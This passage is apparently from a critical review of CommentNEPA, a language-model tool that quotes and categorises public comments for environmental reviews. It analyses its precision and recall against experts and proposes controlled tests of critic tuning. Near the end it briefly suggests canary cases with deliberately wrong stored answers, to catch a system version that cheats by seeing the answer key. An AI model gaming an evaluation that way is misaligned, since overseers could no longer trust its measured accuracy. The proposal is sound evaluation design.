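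Raab and colleagues compared the quotes and bins with experts' earlier work on four real projects. For quotes, precision is the share of CommentNEPA's quoted sentences that experts had also selected, and recall is the share of the experts' selected sentences that CommentNEPA quoted. For bins, the same measures apply to the categories assigned to each letter.

| Project | Letters | Bins | Quote precision | Quote recall | Binning precision | Binning recall |
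|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia nuclear fuel plant | 49 | 19 | 90.7% | 47.0% | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Comanche Peak nuclear plant | 82 | 39 | 58.0% | 30.1% | 37.0% | 42.0% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 26 | 80.8% | 17.9% | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| Western Solar Plan | 1,198 | 62 | 72.7% | 23.5% | 35.7% | 50.7% |
| All | 1,616 | | 73.7% | 23.1% | 38.1% | 49.9% |

An earlier test in PNNL's slides, on 250 letters from the solar and bird projects, had similar results, with 78 to 79 per cent precision and 19 to 20 per cent recall.

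Raab and colleagues describe the quote precision as consistently high, but it was only 58 per cent for Comanche Peak. Precision is also hard to interpret without knowing how much text the experts selected. In an excerpt that the paper presents as typical, the expert had selected the entire text, so any quote from it would have counted as correct. If experts selected 70 per cent of all sentences, quoting at random would achieve a precision of about 70 per cent. A chance-corrected measure or a random baseline would show how much better than chance the 73.7 per cent is.

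Recall is low partly because CommentNEPA quotes few sentences. Recall divided by precision equals the number of sentences quoted divided by the number the experts selected, which is 0.31 if the overall figures pool all the sentences. Recall therefore could not have exceeded 31 per cent, even if every quoted sentence had matched the experts' choices.

Raab and colleagues offer four explanations for the low recall, which fell as letters got longer. The model may miss relevant passages in long texts. It may tend to choose only a few quotes even when it has found more. The two tasks may differ, since CommentNEPA looks for the best support for each concern while experts mark every passage that needs a response. Some experts are "lumpers", who select long passages.

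The same quotes from CommentNEPA could look adequate or poor depending on the style of the expert who handled the letter. In a letter of 20 sentences, for example, a lumper might select 18 and a splitter 8 of those 18. The splitter would then have a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 44 per cent against the lumper. If CommentNEPA quoted four of the splitter's sentences, its recall would be 50 per cent against the splitter and 22 per cent against the lumper.

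Raab and colleagues support this explanation by pointing out that the experts' selections varied much more in length than CommentNEPA's quotes. The standard deviation was 120 per cent of the average length for experts and 55 per cent for CommentNEPA. This is weak evidence that the model is more consistent, because the letters and concerns varied too, and a program that always quoted one sentence would have very low variation even if it chose badly.

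Two experts could mark the same 50 letters to measure one expert's recall against the other's marks. The developers could also split long letters into sections and process each separately. If recall rose sharply, the model had probably been overlooking passages in the full letters. They could also instruct it to quote every supporting passage instead of only the best ones. The most useful check would be for an expert to read a sample of the missed sentences and count how many contain a concern that appears nowhere in CommentNEPA's list. A missed sentence is harmless if it repeats a concern already on the list, but missing the only request for a definition of "sufficiently avoid" could lead to a lawsuit.

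The binning results raise similar doubts. A recall of 50 per cent is far better than random guessing among up to 62 bins, but a better baseline would assign every letter the few most common bins, and Raab and colleagues don't report one. They reasonably suggest that many errors involve categories that are easy to confuse. CommentNEPA also assigned about 31 per cent more bins than the experts did, measured by the same kind of ratio as before. Some of these extra bins may be correct, because CommentNEPA can use one sentence for several concerns, whereas the experts put each passage in a single bin.

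Errors from the extraction stage also carry over, because CommentNEPA can't sort a concern it never extracted. Running the binning stage on the experts' selections would measure its accuracy separately. The comparisons with experts did not cover the summaries of the letters or bins, although the bin summaries are what the agency finally receives.

The run used no expert feedback, and the experts' past work served only as the answer key. As Raab and colleagues acknowledge, the results are therefore a baseline for the task model with uncorrected critics. They do not show whether correcting the critic improves the work.

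According to Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025), users at several agencies were beta testing CommentNEPA that August, so PNNL may have since collected unpublished feedback. The Department of Energy claims that PermitAI, the wider set of tools that includes CommentNEPA, improves efficiency by up to 50 per cent, but this claim is about saving labour, not accuracy.

The existing data could provide a rough measurement of the uncorrected critic without taking any expert time. The database holds the critic's ratings of the extracted quotes, and the experts' selections give a precision and recall for each letter. If the critic's ratings were no higher for letters with good recall than for letters with poor recall, the critic would probably be a poor guide for choosing extraction prompts.

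### Five versions with the same expert effort

To show that correcting the critic during use is worthwhile, a full test has to compare it with other ways of spending the expert's time. Suppose each version gets 17 hours of that time, either for 200 ratings or for something else.

| Version | How it uses the expert's time | What it would mean if the full method did better |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent tuning with experts (the full method) | Ratings correct the critic throughout the run | |
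| Fixed critic | The expert writes the best critic prompt they can before the run | Changing the critic helps |
| Sequential tuning | All the ratings tune the critic before the task prompts change | Corrections on new outputs are worth more than corrections on old ones |
| Concurrent tuning without experts | Ratings only help to choose among the finished pairs of prompts | Expert corrections during the run matter |
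| Expert ratings applied directly to the task | Ratings compare task prompts, with no critic | The critic is worth having |

Comparing task prompts directly, without a critic, is the most important control and the easiest to overlook. With 200 ratings, an expert could rate ten summaries from each of 20 task prompts. This search is crude, but every rating reflects the expert's own standard. If it did as well as the full method, an agency would not need the critic. DUET compared some of the other versions, but it used a reference evaluator instead of experts and did not equalise the effort.

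All five versions should also be allowed the same number of model calls, since a concurrent system could otherwise do better just by trying more prompts. Each version needs several complete runs because the search is partly random, as the wide spreads in some of DUET's comparisons suggest.

New expert ratings should decide the result. If the developers use prediction-powered inference to save expert time, the model's ratings should come from a judge that was not used in any version, and the developers should correct those ratings separately for each version. Wahi's "canary" cases, which no system can pass without cheating, would be easy to add. One example is a letter whose stored answer is deliberately wrong. A version that matches the wrong answer must have had access to the answer key.

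Even 100 final ratings for each version would take about 42 hours, plus tuning time. PNNL could first run a trial that needs no new expert work, using the experts' past selections from the 1,616 letters. For five letters in every 100, the program would reveal the expert's selections, calculate how well CommentNEPA's quotes matched them, and use the score as the expert's rating of the extraction stage. The selections for the other 95 would stay hidden for testing. If most of the experts lumped text into long passages, the critic might learn only to favour longer quotes. But the trial would still test whether a few expert judgements can improve the critic, and through it the extraction of concerns.
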